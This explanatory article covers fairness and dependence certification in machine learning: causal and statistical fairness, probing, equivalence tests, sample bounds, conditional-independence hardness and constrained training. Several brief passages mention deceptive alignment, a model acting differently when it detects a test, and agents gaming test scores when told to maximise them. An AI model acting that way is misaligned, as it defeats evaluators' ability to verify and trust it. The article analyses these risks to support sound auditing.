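# Removing an unwanted dependence during training versus certifying its absence afterward

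## What it means for a model to depend on something it should not

Developers often want a machine-learning model to work without relying on some particular thing. A lender wants its credit decisions not to depend on ethnicity. A company that has agreed to delete a customer's records wants no trace of them in the model it trained on them. A chatbot's developer may want it to lack the knowledge needed to build a weapon, or may want to be sure that it is not pursuing a goal that conflicts with its instructions. In each case, the concern is that the model has an unwanted *dependence*, meaning that it relies on a feature, a piece of training data or a goal that it should not.

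One broad strategy is *removal*, which means changing the data, training objective, architecture or finished weights to prevent or eliminate the dependence. The other is *certification*, which means showing, under stated assumptions and with a stated probability of error, that the finished model lacks the dependence or has it only below some bound. Certification requires more than an *audit*, a test that may find a dependence but cannot show that there is none. A developer can combine the strategies, since testing does not fix the model but is still needed to check whether removal worked.

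### A trained model and its representations

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. To train a loan model, a lender collects past applications and records of who repaid, and chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from those records. An optimisation program then changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Because this procedure does not distinguish legitimate features from illegitimate ones, the model may end up using any feature that helps to lower the loss.

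A neural network computes its output in stages, and the intermediate numbers are its *representations* of the input. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write this as f(x) = c(h(x)), where an encoder h turns the application x into a list of numbers and a classifier c turns that list into a decision. Researchers can train a second small classifier, a *probe*, to predict another property, such as the applicant's ethnicity, from the same list.

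Suppose the lender deletes the ethnicity column before training and keeps income, debts, occupation and postcode. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, discusses a similar bank in *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* It warns that the deletion guarantees little, because the remaining columns can include *proxies*, features that correlate with the deleted one.

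British motor insurers told the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, that they neither collect ethnicity data nor use it in pricing. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues nonetheless found that average premiums rise with the share of minority ethnic residents in an area. In Luton the difference was almost £300. It shrank to £28, on a premium of £627, once they accounted for expected claims, age, type of area and policy features. Whether those prices "depend on ethnicity" has no single answer, because the £300 is the raw difference and the £28 is what remains after an adjustment that itself relies on the insurers' own estimates of expected claims. Barakov and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal.

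### Five senses of dependence

A model depends **statistically** on an attribute when its outputs correlate with that attribute. This dependence is absent when the outputs have the same distribution in every group, a condition called demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1), where Ŷ is the prediction and A the protected attribute.

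A model's decisions can differ by ethnicity even if it never receives ethnicity as an input. Suppose a town has two ethnic groups, A and B, each with 1,000 loan applicants. In group A, 800 live in the North postcode and 200 in the South; in group B, 200 live in the North and 800 in the South. The model approves 50% of applicants from the North and 70% from the South. It therefore approves 400 + 140 = 540 applicants from group A and 100 + 560 = 660 from group B, a gap of 12 percentage points.

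Few lenders could bring such a gap to exactly zero, and the law does not generally require them to. Lenders routinely use income, credit score and debt to predict repayment, and *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that all three correlate with race in the United States. The legal test it describes compares a model with the alternatives. If a model based on credit scores discriminates less than one that relies heavily on zip codes, and costs about the same, the lender should use the credit-score model.

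A model depends **causally** on an attribute if changing that attribute, and nothing else, changes the output. The town's model has no causal dependence on ethnicity because it has no ethnicity field to change. A model can also have causal dependence without correlation. Suppose the lender restores the column and sets a separate pass mark for each group, so that 60% of each gets a loan. This removes the correlation, but an applicant whose score falls between the two pass marks would get a loan as a member of one group and be refused as a member of the other. US discrimination law has names for both problems. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes *disparate impact* as differing rates of adverse outcomes between groups, and *disparate treatment* as the use of demographic information, or proxies for it, to make decisions.

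Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, ran the causal test on language models acting as loan officers. They gave 197 simulated mortgage applications to five openly downloadable models that were current in July 2024. Each application had two versions that differed only in the applicant's stated race. When the prompt included full financial details, the models quoted Black applicants interest rates that were on average 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher. Depending on the model, race changed the quoted rate in 17% to 42% of the applications.

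They then deleted race and gave the applicant's university instead, either Howard, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young, whose students are overwhelmingly Mormon and very rarely Black. The average gaps fell to between 1 and 16 basis points, but for one model, Command R, the share of applications with a changed rate rose from 35% to 51%. This experiment isolates the effect of race less well than the first, because the two universities also differ in religion and much else.

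The condition "and nothing else" is hard to apply when the attribute affects other facts about a person. If housing is segregated, a person's postcode is partly a result of their ethnicity, so an applicant might have lived elsewhere had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor *counterfactually fair* if its output for an individual would have had the same distribution had the attribute been different, with all the consequences of that difference carried through. The town's model has no direct causal dependence on ethnicity, but it would still fail this standard if ethnicity influences where people live.

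Deleting the attribute can even create the problem, as in their example of a red car. An insurer predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer whose model receives only the colour overcharges them. In the linear case, a model that receives both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, leaving only the part that tracks aggressive driving.

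Counterfactual fairness requires an assumed causal model of the world. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this causal definition is nearly equivalent to the statistical one. Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that the claim rests on a misunderstanding. Different causal models can fit the same data equally well but differ in which predictors count as counterfactually fair. Given any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can therefore pick a causal model that explains the data and under which the predictor fails. This means that a table of applicants and decisions, however long, cannot certify counterfactual fairness unless someone also supplies and defends a causal model.

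In the representational sense, a model depends on an attribute if a probe can read it off the model's internal numbers. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute *leaked* if some classifier can predict it from the representation better than chance, and *guarded* if none can. They trained networks on tweets for tasks with no inherent link to the author's demographics, using data balanced so that race, gender and age gave no help. Probes could still recover race with 64.5% accuracy from a network trained to judge sentiment, and gender with 60.1% accuracy from one trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels came from an estimate based on location and wording, so part of what the probe picked up was presumably dialect.

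A model has a **historical** dependence on data if it would have been different had that data been left out of its training. The comparison is between a model trained on the full data D and one trained on D without the *forget set* F, the examples whose influence should be removed. Training involves random choices, so even two runs on identical data produce different weights. The sensible definition therefore compares distributions, and the dependence is absent when training with F and training without it produce the same distribution of models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys fields including *training-data attribution*, which tries to estimate such influence.

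This sense has little to do with the others. The lender might train its model on its officers' past decisions instead of on repayments, and one of those officers might have been prejudiced. According to the ICO guidance, a model trained on such decisions is likely to reproduce the pattern. Deleting that officer's files and retraining ends the model's dependence on them. But if the other officers decided in the same way, the new model will hardly differ from the old one, and the approval gap will remain.

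A dependence is **dispositional** if the model has a goal or tendency that would show in some circumstances, whether or not they have come up. To claim that it is absent is to make a claim about every circumstance in which the model might operate, including untested ones. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves as its developers wish because this serves another goal.

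Cook and Kazinnik's loan experiments show a milder case. They told one model, Mistral, to play a loan officer of a particular race and gave it only the applicant's credit score and race. As a white officer, it quoted Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants. It quoted them 37 less as a Black officer and 1 more as a Latino officer. A persona is not a goal, but an auditor who had tested only the Latino officer would have found almost no difference by race.

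### Presence is not use

The representational sense is the easiest to misread. In the invented town, a probe that predicts "group A" for every applicant from the North and "group B" for every applicant from the South is right 80% of the time. It would be just as accurate if the final decision gave postcode a weight of zero. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties even when the task does not need them.

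To tell presence from use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information and watching what happens. If behaviour gets worse, the model was using it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a probe to confirm that the property is present in the representation. If it is not, there is nothing to test.
2. Remove it. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, deletes the directions that the probe relied on, and repeats until no linear probe beats the constant guess.
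3. Run the rest of the model on the altered representation and compare its performance with the original. As a control, delete the same number of directions at random. If random deletion does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence of use.
4. Hand the true value of the property back and retrain the later layers. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage.

They applied this to BERT, an early language model from Google, on the task of predicting words. A probe could tell where a phrase begins with 85% accuracy, against 59% for a constant guess. Deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe could also identify part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, but deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%, while random deletion cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties they studied, how well a probe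 could read a property did not correlate with how much word prediction depended on it.

The second effect was much smaller in later experiments. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found INLP far too destructive. In two of their three cases, deleting random directions hurt the model more than deleting the targeted ones, so the control failed. Two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, passed the control in all three cases. They delete about one direction per category, whereas INLP deletes hundreds. Removing part of speech now cut word prediction from 94% to 87% with mean projection and to 90% with LEACE. The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the estimated effect of removing it fell from 32 percentage points to between 4 and 7.

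If removing a property changes nothing, the model may still have used it. Elazar and colleagues removed only what a linear probe can find, and when they did so at an early layer, later layers could sometimes recover much of the property. The model may also have finished using the information before the removal, as they suggest for the phrase boundaries.

Proxies cause a further problem. In the town, the representation predicts ethnicity through postcode, so deleting ethnicity also deletes postcode and anything it conveys about the local risk of default. If the decisions change, the fourth step, giving the model the applicants' true ethnicity, becomes important. If the old decisions do not return, the deletion removed something besides ethnicity.

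*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measured this tension across leading methods and found that they all trade completeness (removing the whole property) against selectivity (leaving everything else alone). Interventions that overwrite the property with a different value were more complete and more reliable than those that delete it. One can also push the representation along the relevant direction and see whether the output changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading and pushing together as a stronger test than either alone. Cook and Kazinnik did both. They found that the university cue registered in the same layers as stated race and that pushing against the race direction reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average, which is decent evidence that those models were using the information.

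A model may still use demographic information even if it treats groups equally on one test. In a simulated hiring task, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found internal signals that influence hiring rates and differ between demographic groups, even where the hiring decisions did not directly show a difference.

### Five questions to ask of any guarantee

A statement such as "this model does not use ethnicity" is too vague to be true or false. Five questions make it precise.

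1. **What is claimed?** The claim has to name a sense of dependence and, unless it is total absence, a bound. The town's lender can truthfully report zero direct causal dependence and a twelve-point approval gap in the same sentence.

2. **Over which inputs?** Command R quoted Black applicants 97 basis points *less* than white ones when the prompt gave only race and a credit score, and 23 *more* when it gave a full financial profile. Averages can also conceal a great deal. Sharma gives the example of a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. It reveals little about the group as a whole, but a model can use it to single out those few, so Sharma's test looks for a feature's most revealing value and ignores the average.

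3. **Against which observers?** An attribute can be invisible to one class of classifier and plain to another. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, studied representations from which no linear classifier can predict a two-valued attribute. They proved, for a simplified family of linear classifiers, that a yes/no decision computed from such a representation cannot leak the attribute either. With more than two possible outputs the protection can fail completely. Picture applicants as points on a square, group A in two opposite corners and group B in the other two. No straight line separates the groups. A lender that sorts applicants into four loan products, one per corner, has nonetheless revealed everyone's group to anyone who sees the product.

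4. **With what error probability?** A test uses a finite sample, and a dependence can slip through it. If changing the ethnicity field alters the decision on one application in a hundred, a random sample of 200 applications will miss this about 13% of the time.

5. **On what assumptions?** Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model. A comparison between groups needs to know who belongs to which, and lenders seldom do. They commonly estimate race from surname and address, and Sharma shows that even a well-calibrated estimate pulls the measured rates towards the population average. A real proxy then looks weaker than it is, and can pass a test that it would have failed with the true labels.

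## What a passed test proves about a finished model

The lender in the invented town approves 54% of applicants from group A and 66% from group B. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know these rates samples 50 applicants from each group and runs an ordinary significance test. With samples this small, the measured gap has a standard error (a typical sampling error) of about 10 percentage points, so a 12-point gap is hard to tell from noise. About three times in four, the auditor will find no significant difference.

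A finding of no significant gap proves almost nothing. A significance test assumes there is no gap (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A lender is therefore more likely to pass if it supplies little data. A lender that supplies a lot can fail over a very small gap, because with a million applicants per group the same test would usually flag a gap of a fifth of a percentage point. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, object to significance tests in fairness audits for both reasons.

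### Reversing the burden of proof

In an *equivalence test*, the auditor first chooses a margin δ, the largest acceptable gap. The test then reverses the usual null hypothesis and assumes that the true gap is at least δ in either direction. The lender passes only if the data are strong enough to reject that hypothesis. Schuirmann introduced the standard method in 1987 for drug regulation, to show that two drugs are equivalent and not merely that nobody has detected a difference.

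The method consists of two one-sided tests based on the measured gap, D, and its standard error, SE. One test uses (D + δ)/SE to rule out a true gap of −δ or lower, and the other uses (D − δ)/SE to rule out a true gap of +δ or higher. The lender has to pass both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains that passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end has its own 5% chance of error, and the true gap can be too large in only one direction at a time.

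With a margin of 5 points, approval rates near 60% and a measured gap of 1 point, the lender does not pass when tested on 200 people per group, because the interval runs from about −7 to +9 points. With 1,000 per group, the interval narrows to −2.6 to +4.6 and the lender passes. The lender would have passed a significance test both times.

The auditor has to fix the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, a lender whose interval reaches 7 points could announce a margin of 8. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) calls this perhaps the most important change that equivalence testing makes to study design. The sample also has to match the claim. Testing one model on many people supports a claim about that model, but a claim about a training method requires testing many trained models, because results vary from run to run.

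Huang and Hooker build these rules into an audit with three possible results. A firm passes if the confidence interval lies inside the margins and fails if it lies wholly outside them. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. They tried the audit on published quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, with margins that included a 5% price gap taken from a draft Colorado regulation. All 34 failed. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes with a non-white majority than in white-majority zip codes of comparable risk. The insurance industry disputes the risk measure used in that comparison, and Huang and Hooker present the result as an illustration rather than a judgment of any insurer.

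A test can miss a dependence because its formula for uncertainty is wrong. To test whether a pricing factor stands in for race, auditors fit one regression without race and one with it, then check whether the factor's coefficient changes. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both come from the same prices, so it overstates the uncertainty of the change. The test flagged none of the 34 insurers with the usual formula and 16 with the corrected one.

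### What a random sample can certify

An approval rate is an average of ones and zeros, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from the truth. If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws between 0 and 1 with true mean p, and X̄ is their average, then

P(|X̄ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

The proof uses the fact that, for any s > 0, the probability that X̄ exceeds p by at least t is at most exp(−snt) times the product of the n averages E[exp(s(Xᵢ − p))]. Each average is at most exp(s²/8) because each draw lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(−snt + ns²/8), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the probability of an error of at least t in either direction is at most 2exp(−2nt²).

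Suppose an auditor tests two groups of 10,000 people and allows a 5% chance of error in total, 2.5% for each group. Setting 2·exp(−20,000t²) = 0.025 gives t = √(ln 80 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0148. With at least 95% probability, both measured approval rates are within 1.48 points of the true ones, so the measured gap is within 2.96 points of the true gap. If the measured gap is 1 point, the auditor can certify that the true gap is below 5 points.

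This is a cautious figure. Applying the inequality to the difference itself lowers the error to 1.9 points, and the usual normal approximation gives at most 1.4. But the cautious bound holds at every sample size and for any model, however large or opaque, as long as the auditor drew the people independently from the population the claim is about.

The error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so high precision requires very large samples. By the same calculation, the auditor would need a million people per group to certify a gap to within 0.3 points. With only 100 people in a group, the error on that group's approval rate alone is 15 points. Adding more groups increases the error much less, provided that each is large. The 95% error on the approval rate is 1.4 points for a single group of 10,000 and 2.3 points for a thousand such groups at once, because the number of groups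 enters the calculation only through a logarithm. The computation needed to search through many overlapping groups can still be a serious obstacle.

### Rare failures

Some dependences show up as occasional failures and not as a gap between averages. A chatbot that should lack some piece of dangerous knowledge might reveal it once in several thousand conversations. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

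(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations, the true number of failures may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million clean trials. A single failure among them would raise the bound by more than half.

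Even so, this bound is much tighter than the 2.2% upper bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives after 3,000 clean trials. When every trial is clean, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of trials.

Both calculations assume that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet in use. The Illinois data contain more than 31,000 quotes, but every quote is for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. More quotes for her would not show how the insurers price a 60-year-old with an accident on record. Huang and Hooker's protocol therefore calls for profiles that represent the insurer's actual customers, and for collecting all quotes within a short period in case the insurer updates its model partway through.

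A mismatch between test questions and real ones can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose the chatbot fails only on one type of question, which makes up one in 10,000 test questions but one in 100 real questions. A run of 3,000 test questions will include none of that type 74% of the time. The developer then reports at most 10,000 failures in 10 million uses, but 100,000 occur. Users who look for failures can create such a mismatch, and so can a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

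### Dependence after legitimate factors

Lenders and regulators usually want to know whether decisions still depend on ethnicity among people with the same income, debts and credit history, rather than just whether approval rates differ. In statistical terms, the question is whether the decision X is *conditionally independent* of the group Y given the legitimate factors Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z.

A valid test is easy to build if it doesn't condition on Z. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the group labels at random and checks whether the real data show a stronger association than the shuffled data. This *permutation test* keeps its stated error rate at any sample size and for any distribution. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) proved that no comparable test exists for conditional independence when Z is continuous.

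"The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure" proves a theorem about all distributions of (X, Y, Z) that have a density, whether or not the values must lie inside a fixed bounded region. The theorem holds for any sample size n, any error level α between 0 and 1, and any test, including one that uses random numbers. If the test reports dependence with probability at most α under *every* distribution in this class for which X ⊥ Y | Z, then it also reports dependence with probability at most α under *every* distribution in the class for which X and Y are dependent given Z. At α = 0.05, an auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

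The proof hides X inside Z. Suppose that a test reports dependence with probability above α on some distribution where X and Y are dependent given Z. Round X to a finite number of binary digits and write those digits far out in the binary expansion of Z. The new Z is almost identical to the old one, but it now determines the rounded X, which therefore adds no information about Y once Z is known. This makes the two conditionally independent. A little added noise gives the new distribution a density. Its samples are so close to the original ones that the test still reports dependence with probability above α, exceeding its allowed false-positive rate. The hard part is handling tests that are sensitive to those distant digits. Shah and Peters consider many possible places to hide the digits and show that at least one works.

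*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two quantities that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z plus their own independent noise. They look strongly related, and Z looks irrelevant, although Z accounts for the entire relationship.

That example leads to a false accusation, but the reverse error, a false pass, matters more for certification. Suppose a lender's legitimate factor is a continuous score. If the score's thirtieth decimal digit is even, the lender approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, and if it is odd, the lender does the opposite. Among applicants with exactly the same score, group alone decides who gets a loan. But no two applicants share a score to thirty decimals, and in any range of scores an auditor could examine, half of each group gets a loan. The records therefore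 look just like those of a lender who tosses a coin. An auditor who knew about the thirtieth decimal could check it, but the rule could as easily have used another digit. No test based only on the records can reliably certify the coin-tosser without also certifying some lender of this kind.

An auditor who can run the model would expose this lender at once by changing only the group on an application. This is a strong reason to give auditors access to the model as well as its past decisions. The test helps less when the model depends on group through a proxy.

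### Assumptions that make the question answerable

The theorem applies only when Z is continuous. If Z takes only a few values, as with the town's two postcodes, the auditor can run an ordinary test of independence within each postcode and combine the results. The theorem also does not apply if the auditor knows the exact distribution of either variable given Z.

For a continuous Z, the usual solution is to assume smoothness, meaning that people with nearly equal scores have nearly the same distribution of outcomes. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a method that relies on this assumption. The auditor sorts applicants by score, groups neighbours into small bins, shuffles the decisions within each bin and checks whether the association is stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data. The false-alarm rate is close to the stated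 one if the distribution of outcomes hardly changes within a bin. Bins of just two people can be enough, with at most a constant loss of power when the distributions are smooth. The lender who uses the thirtieth decimal violates the assumption as badly as possible. Few real lenders would do that, but the same data cannot confirm that smoothness holds.

Shah and Peters instead predict X from Z and Y from Z, then test whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate approaches the stated one if both predictions are good enough, roughly if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This replaces an unfamiliar assumption with a familiar one about prediction, but the test only detects dependence that leaves the errors correlated overall. If group A is favoured at some scores and group B at others, the correlations can cancel out and the test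 will miss them. Huang and Hooker's regression has a similar limit, since it measures an average price gap after a linear adjustment for risk.

Many practical tests meet a weaker requirement than the one Shah and Peters used. They are only *pointwise* valid, which means that the false-alarm rate eventually falls to α for each independent distribution, but the sample size needed may differ between distributions. Until September 2026, it was not known whether such a test could also detect every dependence given enough data. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that it cannot. For any sequence of pointwise-valid tests and any ε > 0, there is a dependent distribution on which the long-run detection rate never settles above α + ε, even if the dependent distributions must have smooth densities. Earlier papers had claimed pointwise-valid tests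 that could detect every dependence, but their proofs contained errors.

In the same paper, Sutherland constructs a pointwise-valid test that does better than chance against every dependent distribution and, in the limit of large samples, always detects dependence above a chosen threshold. The test is still a weak basis for a certificate, because pointwise validity doesn't give a sample size at which the stated error rate starts to hold. For any given sample size, there may be a fair lender that the test wrongly flags more than half the time.

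He et al. traced the practical failures of a popular family of these tests to ordinary prediction error, not hidden decimals. If the predictions of X and Y from Z are both slightly wrong in related ways, the leftover errors correlate and look like dependence. In one pair of simulations, the false-alarm rates were 21% and 10%, above the conventional 5%. Collecting more test data makes this worse unless the predictions also improve, because a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the correlation between the errors. Tuning the test to be more sensitive can also raise the false-alarm rate.

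### Using the same test again

Everything so far assumes that the developer finished the model before anyone used the test data. In practice, a developer whose model fails will adjust the training and test again, often on the same people. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways this can go wrong. The first is that picking the best of several candidates favours the luckiest. The second is that repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely: if a useless revision passes 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of twenty unrelated ones passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians can correct for these first two by making each test stricter.

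The third problem, *adaptive dependence*, is harder. A test's stated error rate holds only if the model was chosen without using the test data. Once developers revise the model in response to earlier test results, it depends partly on those data, and the stated rate no longer applies. In a simulation of this effect, the statistician David Freedman selected the variables that looked significant in a dataset of pure noise, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and found apparently significant relationships where there were none.

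Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that the damage from reusing a test depends on how much information it reveals. After k yes-or-no answers, the developer could have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different models, because there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. The chance of error is therefore at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a single model chosen in advance. With 10,000 people, the 95% margin of error on an approval rate grows from 1.4 points to 2.3 after ten answers and to 6 after a hundred. An exact score reveals far more than the single bit in a yes-or-no answer.

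Using a fresh sample for every verdict avoids the problem, but good test data are scarce. Dwork and colleagues therefore proposed a *reusable holdout*, an algorithm called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to the training data but can query the test data only through Thresholdout, asking for averages such as a model's error rate.

1. Thresholdout computes the average on both the training data and the test data.
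2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the training figure holds up.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the test average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any one person in the test data, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of them expose overfitting, meaning a training average that is far from the truth. But with the constants in the theorem, guaranteeing answers to even 100 questions requires about 15 million test records,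 given a tolerance of 3 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one.

A simpler approach is to return only the test's verdict. Sun and colleagues had a language model revise a classifier over 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round and the same 2,000 test cases throughout. When they kept the best-scoring candidate each round, about 19% of the accepted revisions brought no real improvement. Yet this rule overstated the final improvement by only 0.43 points, so a reused test can give a nearly correct score even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. Their method tells the language model only which candidate, if any, was accepted, and divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs, and the final classifiers were about as good as those chosen by best score.

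Reusing a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks with repeated access to test scores, and saw no overfitting. They attribute this to successful strategies being short, familiar recipes with little room for the quirks of one test set. But when they gave agents the individual test cases and told them to maximise the score by any means, the model did over 10% better on the test than on fresh data at 38 of the 102 points they checked.

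## Fairness constraints during training and fairness audits afterward

A lender that expects an audit of its approval rates can train its model with a limit on the gap in those rates between groups. The optimiser then searches for the most accurate model within that limit.

The lender in the invented town first has to decide what to equalise. *Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires equal approval rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The lender's approval rates of 54% and 66% have a ratio of 0.82, so it would satisfy the four-fifths rule despite the 12-point gap.

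Statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups, regardless of who would repay. If 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 800 of the 1,000 in group B would repay, a lender that approved exactly those applicants would fail the test, because its approval rates would be 60% and 80%. A lender that chose carefully in one group and at random in the other could pass, as long as the two rates matched.

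Other definitions compare error rates. Suppose Y is the true outcome (1 if the applicant repays) and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The *false positive rate* in group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), the share of people with a negative outcome for whom the model predicts a positive one. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. In crime prediction, it is a false alarm, so equal false positive rates matter most there. *Equalized odds* requires both false positive rates and true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), to be equal across groups. The lender with perfect foresight satisfies it. But equalized odds depends on the recorded outcomes being correct, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

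### Putting a price on the gap

For statistical parity, the training problem is to minimise the error rate err(h) over classifiers h, subject to every group's approval rate lying within ε of the overall rate. The usual way to handle such a limit is a *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraints to the loss as penalties:

L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ·(vₖ(h) − ε), with every λₖ ≥ 0.

Here vₖ(h) is one of the signed gaps, such as group B's approval rate minus the overall rate, and λₖ is the penalty weight for exceeding the limit ε on that gap. An opponent trying to make L as large as possible would raise λₖ without bound if the gap exceeds ε and set it to zero if the gap is below ε. The classifier with the lowest L against this opponent is therefore the most accurate one that keeps every gap at or below ε.

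Agarwal and colleagues showed that the penalties can be divided among individual training examples, so any learning algorithm that can penalize some mistakes more than others can be used. Suppose the opponent sets a penalty of 0.1 on group B's excess. Because the town's two groups are equal in size, approving anyone in group B then adds 0.1 to the loss and approving anyone in group A subtracts 0.1, on a scale where a wrong decision adds 1. Without penalties, the best rule is to approve people whose chance of repaying is above 50%. If the model uses postcode and income but not ethnicity, the penalties change this threshold by postcode. In the North, where 80% of applicants belong to group A, each approval subtracts 0.06 on average, so if the mix is the same at every income, the threshold falls to 47%, while in the South it rises to 53%. The model's statistical dependence on ethnicity shrinks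 because training has made it use postcode partly as a proxy for ethnicity.

The full method is a game between two programs, a learner and a penalty player:

1. The penalty player starts with equal prices on all the constraints, with a cap B on their total.
2. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total cost at those prices.
3. The penalty player measures each gap, then shifts the prices towards the constraints that the classifier violates most.
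4. The players repeat these moves. The program averages all the classifiers and all the prices so far, and stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing its choice.

The result is a collection of classifiers, and the lender draws one at random for each decision. Mixing classifiers can give a better balance of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier, but two identical applicants may get different decisions. With only a few constraints, the lender can instead try a grid of penalties for violating them and keep the best single classifier.

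If the learner finds the best classifier every time, the average comes close to the lowest error that any fair mixture can reach. On new data, a group's gap can still exceed the limit by an amount that typically shrinks like 1/√nₐ, where nₐ is the number of training examples from that group, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest groups.

In tests on income, reoffending, bar exam and occupation data, almost all the methods that Agarwal and colleagues compared cut the gap substantially with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, where the error rose most in relative terms. Fairlearn, an open-source library, now includes their method. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, the library's version works with any learning algorithm that can fit data and make predictions.

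### Giving the constraint its own data

A flexible model can satisfy a limit on its training examples but not on other people, just as it can memorise which borrowers repaid. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, trained a neural network to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. The share of reoffenders flagged in any group was supposed to exceed the overall share by at most 5%. Without a constraint in training, the network broke this limit by 0.4 percentage points on the training data and 4.6 points on new data. When the constraint was enforced on the training data, there was almost no violation there to correct, and the violation on new data was still 3.8 points.

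Their remedy is to split the data, so that the learner fits the model on one half and the penalty player measures the gaps on the other. On COMPAS, this cut the violation on new data to 0.4 points, while the error rate rose from 35.3% to 37.8%.

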